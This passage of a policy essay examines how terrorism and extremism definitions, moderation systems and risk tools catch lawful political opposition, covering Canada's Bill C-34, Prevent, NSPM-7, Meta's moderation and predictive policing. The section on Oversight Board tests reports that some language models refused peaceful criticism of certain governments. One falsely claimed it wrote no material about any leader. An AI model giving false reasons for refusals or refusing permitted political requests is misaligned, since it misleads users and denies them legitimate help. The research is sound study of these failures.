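| Conduct | Any act or omission | Physical violence against a person, or property damage | Narrower |
| Motive | Political, religious or ideological, "in whole or in part" | Political, religious or ideological | Little change |
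| Intention | To intimidate the public about its security, or to compel someone to act | To intimidate the public, to compel someone to act, or to undermine institutions or stability | Wider |
| Harm to people | The person intentionally causes death, serious injury, danger to life or a serious risk to public health or safety | The act "could cause" serious injury, danger to life or such a risk | Wider |
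| Property damage | Substantial, and likely to lead to one of those harms | Any damage, if the act could cause one of those harms | Wider |
| Disrupting essential services | Included, with an exception for protest | Not enough without violence or damage | Narrower |

The words "could cause" probably matter most. Under the Code, a person must intend to kill, injure or endanger others, or must intentionally do substantial damage that is likely to have such a result. Attempts and threats also count, so nobody has to get hurt. Under the bill, an act of damage qualifies if it could put someone in danger, whatever the person who did it expected. Damage to a railway or a power line usually meets that test.

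Critics have also objected strongly to the phrase "undermining, weakening or destroying fundamental institutions or political, economic or social stability". ICLMG's *Much Needed Online Safety Rules Must Not be Used as Backdoor* (2026), a statement from a coalition of Canadian civil liberties groups, says the phrase is "incredibly broad" and that neither the bill nor the Code defines it. The phrase only describes an intention, and the act must still involve violence or damage. A general strike without either is therefore not covered, even though it is meant to weaken economic stability, at least briefly. Most protesters who damage property also want to make a government do something, which already meets the intention requirement in both definitions. The phrase therefore mainly adds people who make no demand, such as someone who burns down a bank out of hatred for banks. European Union law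 has had similar wording since 2002, but it requires an aim to "seriously" destabilise or destroy a country's basic structures.

The bill also defines terrorism or violent extremism *content*, which includes content that "actively encourages" such an act or promotes one in a way that "could reasonably be expected to encourage others". ICLMG's criticism leaves out the word "actively", which makes the first part look wider than it is. The Code covers counselling an act of terrorism, which in Canadian law means roughly urging or inciting someone to commit it. In 2015 Parliament also made it a crime to advocate or promote terrorism offences "in general", and in 2019 it replaced those words with counselling. Bill C-34 would bring "promotes" back, but only as a standard for companies, so nobody would go to prison for a post because it met the bill's definition.

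### How far the exception for protest reaches

The Code exempts advocacy, protest and dissent only from its clause on serious disruption of an essential service. ICLMG overstates this exception when it also objects that the bill has no equivalent. Under the exception, protesters who stop a railway are exempt if they do not intend to kill, injure or endanger anyone. Their protest need not be legal, because Parliament removed the word "lawful" from the draft in 2001. But the exception does not help a person whom prosecutors accuse of intentionally causing a serious risk to public health, even by peaceful means.

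Long before Bill C-34, a civil liberties association in British Columbia argued in a court submission that the Code's definition could cover members of the Occupy movement, or Aboriginal groups who disrupt essential services in a way that risks health and safety (BCCLA, 2012). Momin Khawaja, one of the defendants in that litigation, had challenged the definition as vague and overbroad. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *R v Khawaja 2012 criminalizing terrorism is constitutional* (2013), a judge in 2006 rejected only the clause requiring a political, religious or ideological motive. The Ontario Court of Appeal restored that clause in 2010, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012.

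The people who apply the Code can do so more narrowly than it is written. According to openparliament.ca, Bill Blair, speaking as a minister, said that when a protest becomes unlawful, officials "don't make the immediate nexus to terrorism". A terrorism prosecution also needs an attorney general's consent and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A moderator or classifier applying the bill's definition would have none of these checks and would often decide in seconds.

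### One post under both definitions

Suppose someone writes: "From Friday we sit on the tracks at Mill Road. No freight moves until they cancel the pipeline."

Under the Code, the motive is political and the aim is to compel the government. The blockade may seriously disrupt an essential service, but the exception applies because the blockade is a protest and nothing in the post suggests that the writer wants anyone hurt. The exception would not apply if the trains carried chlorine for a city's drinking water and the organisers wanted the water to become unsafe.

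The post is also acceptable under Bill C-34, for the simpler reason that sitting on the tracks is neither violence nor property damage. The new definition is safer than the old one for a peaceful blockade.

The post might add a third sentence, "Bring bolt cutters for the gate." Cutting someone else's padlock is a crime, so this is no longer dissent in the strict sense, but few people would call it terrorism. It very probably isn't terrorism under the Code, because cutting a padlock is not substantial damage and the exception still covers the blockade. Under the bill, the cut padlock is property damage, the writer wants to compel the government, and opening the gate could let people onto a line where a train might hit them. A cautious company could therefore classify the post as terrorism or violent extremism content. A court might well read the bill more narrowly, but the company would have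 to decide long before any court did.

The post fits the bill's "content that incites violence" category even better, because that category includes content that actively encourages property damage and could lead someone to seriously disrupt an essential service. ICLMG wants the government to drop the terrorism category and rely on this one, so that companies would not have to judge anyone's motives. That is a good reason, but the change would not protect the person with the bolt cutters, because the incitement category has no exception for protest either. It also lacks the terrorism category's exclusion for content with a "legitimate purpose", such as journalism, education or art. A vague exclusion is probably better than none, although ICLMG fairly asks who would decide which purposes are legitimate.

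The drafters set a clearer limit for hatred, stating that content does not count as hateful solely because it expresses dislike or because it humiliates or offends someone. They could have written an equivalent exclusion for protest.

### What chatbot companies would have to do

Bill C-34 would regulate chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship, if they have enough users or if the government designates them as a significant risk. Operators would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content to users. This duty applies only to what the chatbot writes. If an activist asked for help wording the blockade post, the duty would most likely lead the chatbot to refuse.

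Another duty depends on the user's words. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. This would help many people in danger. It might also interrupt a hunger striker who wants help with a press statement, or someone who mentions a plan to sit on a railway line, since that could get a person killed.

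The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content. But a company can hardly interrupt conversations that contain it without software that scans every conversation. The bill exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with a chatbot.

Operators would also have to reduce the risk of a chatbot posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into emotional attachment, or encouraging violence. The government could add other behaviours to this list by regulation. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would write guidelines on when companies should notify the federal police.

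Canada's Bill C-34 would protect expression less on chatbots than on social media. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, regulated services in general, including social media companies, would not have to take measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but the section on harmful content from chatbots does not contain that limit. Chatbot users would have only the weaker protection that the Commission must take freedom of expression into account when it makes rules.

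A violation could cost a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day would count as a new violation. Fines for defying the Commission's orders could reach C$20 million or 5% of revenue. A company that had taken all due care would have a defence. But the bill sets no penalty for suppressing too much lawful speech. In the formula for when to act, *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*), the fines raise *b*, the company's cost of missing a harmful case, but not *a*, its cost of acting on a harmless one, so the company's best threshold for acting falls.

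When the Commission judges a social media company's measures, it must consider whether they discriminate on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. This safeguard might have helped protect lawful opposition if the list, which includes race, religion and sex, also included political opinion.

### The dispute over the bill

The day after the government introduced the bill, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association predicted that companies would "over-comply" with such broad duties at users' expense. It wants the bill to prohibit disproportionate limits on expression, not just avoid requiring them. The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group that also opposes the bill's ban on accounts for under-16s, makes the same prediction about the duties on chatbots. CMPAC (2026), a Muslim advocacy group, argues that Canada can address harmful content by concentrating on clearly defined crimes,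 without expanding its definitions of terrorism.

In November, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* that the CCLA was also worried about shadow banning, which means hiding a person's posts without telling them. The bill partly prevents this by requiring social media companies to tell users when someone has flagged their post and what the company did in response. The rule does not cover posts flagged only by the company's own classifier, although those posts need it most.

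Marc Miller, the minister responsible, argued to a parliamentary committee that online hate leads to suicide, self-harm and violence against others, and mentioned the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The government also argues that it has defined the seven categories of harmful content narrowly, and that companies may choose how to respond, for example with warnings or limits on sharing. They must remove only sexual material involving children and intimate images shared without consent. So the bolt-cutter post could stay online, and companies might simply recommend it to fewer people. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, asked politicians whether he had a constitutional right "to receive amplified information".

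Owen's question is a good reply to people who treat any loss of reach as censorship. It is less convincing for chatbots, which do not amplify posts. When a chatbot declines to help write a leaflet, the user loses that help. A company that fears a large fine may remove a post even where the law would accept a warning. If it removes the post as incitement or terrorism content, it must keep the post and the related data for a year, so a mistaken removal also creates a record.

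The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression among the rights the bill may affect. That right covers any attempt to convey meaning except through violence or threats of violence, so the government would have to justify any limit the bill placed on a peaceful blockader's post.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. The law professor Michael Geist noted in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. MediaPolicy.ca reports that one day of public testimony remains and that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which amendments succeed. In his testimony to the committee, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist counted 50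 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission. These include what companies must do about harmful content. The definitions' effect on protesters could therefore change considerably after Parliament has voted, even if their wording stays the same.

### Extremism as a vulnerability

Britain's Prevent programme treats extremism partly as a danger to the extremist. Teachers, doctors and others refer people they fear are being drawn into terrorism, and a panel may offer those people voluntary support through a scheme called Channel. In 2011 the government defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", including democracy and the rule of law, so the definition covers an anarchist who has only ever written pamphlets.

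To assess people for Channel, officials adapted the Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG22+), which prison psychologists had developed for people already convicted of extremist offences. The guidelines contain 22 factors under three headings: engagement with a group or cause, intent to cause harm, and capability to cause it. The plus sign means that assessors can add other factors. Channel's version included "feelings of grievance and injustice" and "a desire for political or moral change". Nearly everyone who joins a campaign has both. Soviet psychiatrists called the desire for such change "reform delusions". Other factors, such as dehumanising an enemy, separate campaigners from attackers much better. Defenders of the tool point out that assessors should judge the whole person rather than add up points.

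Little evidence supports using these factors to assess the public. Knowing that many convicted terrorists had a grievance helps little without knowing how many harmless people have one. Beverly Powis and colleagues examined how the factors group together in assessments of 171 convicted extremists, but such a study cannot show whether the factors predict violence in a schoolboy who has committed no crime. In 2016 the Royal College of Psychiatrists called on the government to publish the evidence behind the tool. Extending the tool from prisoners to the public was both horizontal creep and drift in use.

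In January 2020 the *Guardian* revealed that counter-terrorism police in south-east England had included Extinction Rebellion, a non-violent climate group, in a guide to extremist ideologies for those who work with young people. The police called the inclusion an error of judgment and withdrew the guide, but only after the newspaper had obtained a copy.

The UK's Prevent programme has also failed to act on a real threat. Schools referred a teenager named Axel Rudakubana to it three times between 2019 and 2021. Officials closed his case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. In July 2024 he murdered three girls in Southport. A system that focuses on political belief can therefore scrutinize climate activists and still miss a future killer who has no clear ideology.

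A 2026 plan would apply the idea of vulnerability to chatbots by steering ChatGPT users who show extremist tendencies towards support. A company can reasonably offer help at a low threshold, as it does with suicide helplines. But "extremist tendencies" is much vaguer than suicidal intent, and a user who is offered help after criticising the government learns that the company sees his politics as a sign that he needs it. The plan would be much more worrying if the company also kept a list of the people it had steered towards support.

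### Opinions as indicators of terrorism

In September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, US President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It directs federal investigators to pursue the networks behind political violence and lists "common threads" that supposedly run through this violence: anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality.

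NSPM-7 is a presidential memorandum, so it cannot change the statutory definition of domestic terrorism, which requires a criminal act dangerous to human life. It instead adds signs for recognising terrorists, which makes it closer to drift in measurement. Every sign it lists is an opinion or attitude that Americans may lawfully hold.

Views such as anti-capitalism would be poor signs of planned violence. Suppose that 1,000 Americans are planning political violence and 900 of them are anti-capitalists, while another 30 million anti-capitalists are planning none. These figures are invented and chosen to favor the memorandum's approach. Searching for anti-capitalists would catch 90% of the plotters, but only about 0.003% of the people flagged would be plotting violence.

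On 4 December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued instructions for carrying out the memorandum. She told the FBI to compile a list of groups that may be engaged in domestic terrorism, and in describing their beliefs she added "radical gender ideology" and opposition to immigration enforcement.

Defenders of NSPM-7 reply that the violence is real. Gunmen tried to kill Trump twice in 2024, and another fired on an immigration office in Dallas the day before he signed the memorandum. They add that detectives always study motives, and that the memorandum is aimed at people who commit, organise or pay for crimes. Existing rules also forbid the FBI to investigate anyone solely for constitutionally protected speech. The argument about motives is strong when investigators already have a suspect or a crime, but weak when they are deciding whom to look at, which is mostly what a list of suspect groups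 is useful for.

Conservatives have made the same complaint about the FBI. In January 2023 its office in Richmond, Virginia, produced a memo linking some traditionalist Catholics to violent extremism, and the bureau withdrew the memo after it leaked.

### When software enforces the written definition

Parliaments change definitions slowly and in public. Bill C-34 has been before the Canadian parliament for six months, and lawyers have argued over single words in it. But a company can change its definition in an afternoon if its classifier is given a written policy with each message it classifies, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is.

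Suppose a platform's policy is "Flag posts that urge people to damage property in ways likely to endanger life." The model would probably let the bolt-cutter post through. If an employee then changes "likely to endanger life" to "that could endanger life", the model may flag the next copy of the post. If the platform has stored last year's posts, it can also apply the new wording to them and penalise people for what they wrote under the old wording. Making the same change by retraining a traditional classifier would have taken more people, some of whom might have objected.

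The same speed helps a company that wants to correct a mistake. A manager who learns that the system is flagging strikers can add a sentence about strikes to the policy and test it within the hour. A written policy is also much easier to inspect than the internal numbers of a trained model, if the company keeps the old versions and lets someone see them.

Vague words remain a problem even if nobody edits them. If a policy prohibits content that undermines "social stability", a model's interpretation of that phrase will depend on its training, so two models could apply the same policy differently. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore start flagging calls to strike without changing the policy's wording.

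## What content moderation shows about opposition mistaken for harm

A platform can keep the same rule against praising terrorists for years while its moderators and software start removing different posts under it. Social media companies have the longest record of this measurement drift because they apply written rules to enormous amounts of political speech. Sometimes the people who label posts change their standards without noticing. In other cases, the software relies on a proxy, such as a religious word or a quoted insult, that is as common in political speech as in harmful posts.

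### Why labellers' standards move

In 2018 experiments by Levari and colleagues, volunteers began to call purple dots blue, which shows how easily labelers' standards can change.

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. The dots ranged from purple to blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the blue share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the students who saw few blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier rejected, while the other students' judgments had hardly changed. The change affected dots in the middle of the range, since nobody mistook a very purple dot for a blue one.

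The category still widened when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they made the drop sudden instead of gradual. In a study of 91 students, telling them to be consistent did not help. Adding a $10 prize for each of the five most consistent students reduced the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed.

The last experiment is the closest to content moderation. Eighty-four students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

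All 342 participants in the seven experiments were Harvard students, and unlike moderators, they had no written definition to consult. The experiments therefore show that standards can shift within an hour, but they don't measure how far a trained moderator's standards shift over a year.

Later work found that the effect depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, the category widened again. When the program told people after each dot whether they had been right, it narrowed. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

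Moderators who never learn which of their removals were mistaken are much like the people without feedback. Telling them would probably protect harmless posts, but it could also make them miss real threats. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated airport X-rays in which people missed far more guns and knives when weapons were in 2% of bags than when they were in half. And if a supervisor's standards have widened too, she will teach the wider standard to everyone she corrects.

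The effect is not universal even among people. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a very small neural network on a similar sequence, and it did the opposite of what Levari's students did. In a test where 16% of items belonged to the rare category, the network identified only 61% of those items but nearly all the common ones. Software trained to minimise total errors tends to favour the common category.

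That network was far simpler than a language model. A language model given a policy usually judges each message separately, so a run of harmless messages cannot shift its standard as it shifted the students'. But it can still acquire a widened standard from the human labels developers use to train or test it. It may also be hard to correct with context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most models used as judges kept most of their verdicts when researchers gave them new context. The researchers did not vary how common harmful cases were, so they did not test Levari's effect. But their result suggests that a model might flag a user's angry message even when his earlier messages show that it is harmless.

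### From Syrian war videos to Palestinian posts

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning on a large scale to find extremist videos. That summer it took down many videos, and some whole channels, from Syrians and monitoring groups documenting the war. YouTube's rules allowed documentary footage, but a film of an execution looks much the same whether the killers uploaded it to win recruits or a witness uploaded it as evidence. YouTube restored some of the channels after complaints.

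The best-known count of the loss comes from Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage. By June 2020 it had saved nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos, and about 21% of them were no longer on the site. That share is not a rate of wrongful removal, because the group chose which videos to save, some uploaders deleted or hid their own, and some of the missing videos may have been propaganda. The losses still matter because Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and prosecutors may now want the evidence.

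In May 2021, during protests in East Jerusalem and fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta, which owns both platforms, hired the consultancy BSR to investigate. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed harmful posts in Hebrew. Meta's rules were the same for both languages, but it had a classifier for hostile speech only for Arabic.

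BSR also traced a smaller mistake to a worker at an outsourcing company, who had put #AlAqsa, a hashtag for the mosque in Jerusalem, on a list of blocked terms. The worker had taken the term from a US government sanctions list that included an armed group with "Al Aqsa" in its name.

BSR concluded that Meta had not intended any of this bias. It worked from Meta's internal data, individual cases, and interviews with staff and affected users, so it saw much more than an outsider could. But the published review doesn't give the error rates, so readers can't tell how large the gap between the languages was. It also covers a single crisis, when moderators were under unusual pressure.

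Meta later built a Hebrew classifier. Meta normally hid comments that its software rated at least 80% likely to be hostile. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered this threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were accurate, about three out of four comments just above the new threshold were harmless. Meta was facing a surge of hateful comments and may have thought this worthwhile, especially as hiding a comment is milder than banning its author. But Palestinians had more harmless comments hidden than people elsewhere did under the same written rule.

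Human Rights Watch then collected individual cases for *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), which examined 1,050 removals and other restrictions from October and November 2023. It judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. The organisation had asked for examples through its own social media accounts, and people who felt wronged sent them in, so the count cannot show how often Meta made mistakes or whether it treated the two sides differently. The cases are much better evidence of what happened to the people who replied. In more than 300 cases, for instance, the user could not appeal because the appeal system did not work.

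The Arabic word "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. It is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or air strikes, and some parents give it to their sons as a name. Meta prohibited praise for people on its list of dangerous individuals, and in practice it assumed that calling any of them "shaheed" was praise, whatever the rest of the post said.

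In March 2024 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, advised it to drop this assumption. The Board wanted Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta agreed that July. The Board relied on Meta's account, public comments and expert advice. It did not check a sample of removed posts, so although its opinion makes a strong case that the word was a bad proxy, it does not show how many of those posts were harmless.

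### Meta's error figures since 2025

In January 2025, Meta said it was removing millions of items a day and that one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It announced that it would stop using software to search for less serious violations and would act on them only after users reported them. It would also require more certainty before removing a post. In the same announcement, it relaxed its rules on immigration and gender.

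However, Meta continued to search automatically for terrorism, along with child abuse, drugs and fraud. The change therefore helped the people in the Syrian and Palestinian cases least, because Meta and YouTube had mostly mistaken their posts for support of terrorists.

By late 2025 Meta was reporting a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that up to one removal in ten on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram was still wrong. Relaxing moderation may also have exposed users to more violent and graphic content. Meta's estimate of its share of views rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025.

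Meta did not break these precision figures down by language or political subject, so the error rate for Arabic posts about Gaza could be much higher than they suggest. A removal also counts as correct in these figures if it followed Meta's policy. Before July 2024, that included deleting a harmless post because it called a listed person "shaheed". A company cannot find this kind of error by checking whether its moderators follow its instructions, because the instructions themselves contain the bad proxy.

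### When the removed posts did praise violence

Defenders of strict moderation rightly point out that some of the political content the platforms removed did praise murder. The Islamic State used YouTube to recruit, and after 7 October some people celebrated the killing of Israeli civilians. Users who did so are unlikely to send their posts to Human Rights Watch, so a collection of complaints will mostly leave such posts out. There is also no evidence in Meta's own figures that most removals are wrong.

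A rule can be right about most of the posts it removes and still use a proxy that catches lawful opposition. The Oversight Board's rulings suggest that moderators can often tell harmful posts from lawful opposition if they read the whole post. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) lists several of these rulings. The Board decided that Iranians could post a protest slogan that literally wishes death on Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader, because protesters use it to mean "down with Khamenei". It also protected a post that expressed dislike of Japan's prime minister in violent but figurative language.

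The Board also ruled that Meta should have removed posts supporting the 2024 riots in Britain and a speech in which Cambodia's prime minister threatened his opponents. In the Cambodian case the threat came from the government, so a classifier that treated hostility to officials as the sign of danger would have missed it.

Such careful reading takes time, and the Board chooses very few cases. A platform that removes millions of items a day has to leave most decisions to software.

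### One definition, several models

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) show in *Beyond the pale* how differently language models can apply the same written definition. They gave several models definitions of extremism and asked them to find extremist texts in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. One definition, from the British government and newer than the 2011 Prevent definition, describes ideologies based on "violence, hatred or intolerance".

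Under that British definition, Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 587 documents and Google's Gemma 4 flagged 195. GPT-4o mini then checked each flag, which reduced the counts to 225 and 150. This second check removed most of the disagreement, though two models can make the same mistake.

Mattheis, who studies extremism, then read 30 of the documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged, ten for each of three definitions. She judged ten of them extremist, including two that openly called for violence. Another six were hate speech without an extremist message. The rest included four news articles and one text that argued against extremism and political polarisation. So the models found dangerous material, but they also flagged writing that reported on it or opposed it. The proportions are imprecise because one person read only 30 documents, and we can infer little about error rates in private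 chats from a sample of web pages.

A model's political outlook can also affect its decisions. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested this with personas, short descriptions of invented people for a model to imitate. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 personas. For each model, they chose personas at the extremes of the results and had the model judge the same hateful and harmless content while imitating them.

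Giving the models personas hardly changed their overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, classified 80.8% of statements correctly with no persona and 81.3% on average with one. But how readily a model called something hateful depended on the persona. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of statements when given right-wing authoritarian personas and 36.7% when given left-wing libertarian ones. The published precision and recall imply that its false-positive rate was roughly 20% with the former and 24% with the latter.

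The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B recognised posts against four of those groups as hateful.

| Group under attack | With left-wing personas | With right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |

With either kind of persona, the model was more likely to recognise hatred when it targeted the persona's own side. The smallest text model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not show this pattern and instead flagged more of everything with left-wing personas.

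Human labellers had marked all 688 posts as hateful, so the percentages measure what share of hateful posts the model caught. They don't measure whether it would also flag a harmless attack on conservatives or liberals. Moderation companies also have no obvious reason to give a classifier an extreme political persona. The risk is more realistic when developers use models with personas to produce training labels, as some researchers have proposed, to represent more points of view. If the mix of personas were lopsided, a classifier trained on their labels could protect one party's supporters better than another's, and its overall accuracy might still look normal.

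### Opponents of sexism who sound sexist

People who object to abuse often have to name or repeat it. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) examined whether language models can tell such objections from the abuse itself. They collected tweets about women in the British Parliament around political controversies in 2022. One controversy was over a newspaper story alleging that Angela Rayner, a senior Labour politician, crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

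Human annotators labelled 112 of the 1,343 tweets sexist, 108 anti-sexist and 1,123 neither. A platform would most want to look for sexism in April, the month of the Rayner story, but anti-sexist tweets outnumbered sexist ones that month by 60 to 47.

The researchers asked five small open models to sort the tweets into the same three categories. One tweet claimed that many Conservatives were terrified of a politician and had therefore "resorted to misogynist slurs". A model classified it as sexist, although its author was criticising sexism and attacking a political party for it. Overall, the models labelled too many tweets sexist and were often confident when wrong.

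More detailed instructions did not reliably improve accuracy. The researchers tried four prompts, from a short description of the model's role to detailed guidance with examples. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 68% of the time with the short prompt and only 53% with the most detailed one. The best result from any model and prompt was 84%, barely above the 83.6% a program would get by answering "neither" every time.

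The study has some serious limits. It gives examples and charts but no exact rate at which models called anti-sexist tweets sexist. Where three annotators had read a tweet, the researchers made the unusual choice of keeping the least popular label, to preserve minority views. A model could therefore agree with two of the three annotators and still be marked wrong. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. The figures probably exaggerate the errors a large company would make today, though cheap small models remain attractive to anyone who has to scan every message.

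This is the same kind of mistake as with the Syrian videos. Someone shows a harm in order to condemn it, and the software responds only to the harm shown.

### When models refuse to criticise a government

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether language models would help users criticise governments. The test measured refusals to write, not whether any system would flag the user who asked. Refusing a request is much less harmful than referring the user to the police, but refusals can show which political requests a model treats as risky.

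The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It used seven prompts about four leaders or institutions in each place, and sent every version to each of ten commercial models five times. This produced 13,524 answers, not counting technical failures. Software labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

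Two of the prompts asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem. The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
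| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, sometimes with the false explanation that it did not produce such material about any political leader. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only one refusal could not have known that the explanation was false.

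The Board says that it cannot determine the cause of the refusals. Some mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king, so models may have absorbed other countries' censorship laws. But Taiwan, where people may freely criticise the government, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. This suggests that some models avoid subjects that seem sensitive, whether or not any law forbids them.

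Training data may partly explain this. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. Governments that control the press also shape much of the text in their languages, and a model trained on thousands of copies of an official story may treat each copy as independent evidence. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots.

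The models refused requests for material that depicted or justified violence at almost the same rate for permissive governments (94%) and restrictive ones (92%), but they were more cautious about restrictive governments when the request was peaceful. When they advised against protesting, they often cited the user's own safety. The word "risk" appeared in the reasoning for 57% of such answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12% for permissive ones. That advice is sensible for someone in Riyadh, but the Board sent its requests from Australia, where protesting against the Saudi government is much less dangerous.

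The Board tested only in English, with a small set of prompts, and it queried the models directly instead of through the chatbots most people use. Companies have since replaced several of the models. A model that refuses to write a flyer against Xi also would not necessarily flag a user who had written one, since a classifier works from a different instruction. But many companies now use language models for moderation as well as for writing. If a model associates criticism of certain governments with danger, the same association could affect its scores when it applies a policy against "dangerous" content. An operator could check this with a matched-pair test, giving the classifier two flyers that differ only in the government they criticise.

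## What predictive policing shows about feedback and risk lists

A classifier's bias can grow if its decisions supply its future training data. Police who keep searching one street find offences there, then use the records as a reason to search it again. Researchers have studied this feedback loop most closely in predictive policing, the use of past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

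### How the loop works

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with an urn of coloured balls. For example, one police officer might cover two neighbourhoods, A and B, with equal crime. He has a 10% chance of finding an offence on each visit to either. But the old records list 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, perhaps because officers used to visit A more often.

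The urn therefore starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood it stands for, and puts the ball back. He adds another ball for that neighbourhood only if he finds an offence there.

He goes to A 60% of the time, so there is a 60% chance that his next discovery is in A, which would then have 61 of 101 balls. There is a 40% chance that it is in B, which would leave A with 60 of 101. On average, A's new share is

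0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6.

The same calculation works after every later discovery, so on average A keeps 60% of the patrols indefinitely, although it has only half the crime. In any single city, A's share varies for a while and then settles at a random value, drawn from a Beta(60, 40) distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A therefore has only about a 2% chance of ending up with half the patrols or fewer.

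Meanwhile, the evidence against A seems to get stronger. After 1,000 more discoveries, the expected totals are 660 and 440. An analyst who saw only those totals would be almost certain that A had more crime.

The result is worse if the officer always goes to the neighbourhood with the higher count, because he then never visits B. After 1,000 discoveries, the totals are 1,060 for A and 40 for B, and A's share is 96% and still rising. PredPol, the best-known commercial system, worked more like this, because departments sent officers each day to the places with the highest predicted crime.

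Feedback also exaggerates real differences in crime. Suppose the officer goes back to drawing balls, but finds offences on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually receive all the patrols. The two counts grow like savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest, so the second eventually holds nearly all the money.

The loop can be very slow, though. By a rough calculation from the same starting counts, B would catch up only after about 7,000 records and reach 90% only after more than 100 trillion. The loop is much faster when the difference is larger and old records expire. In a simulation based on two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, nearly all patrols went to one of them within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 57%.

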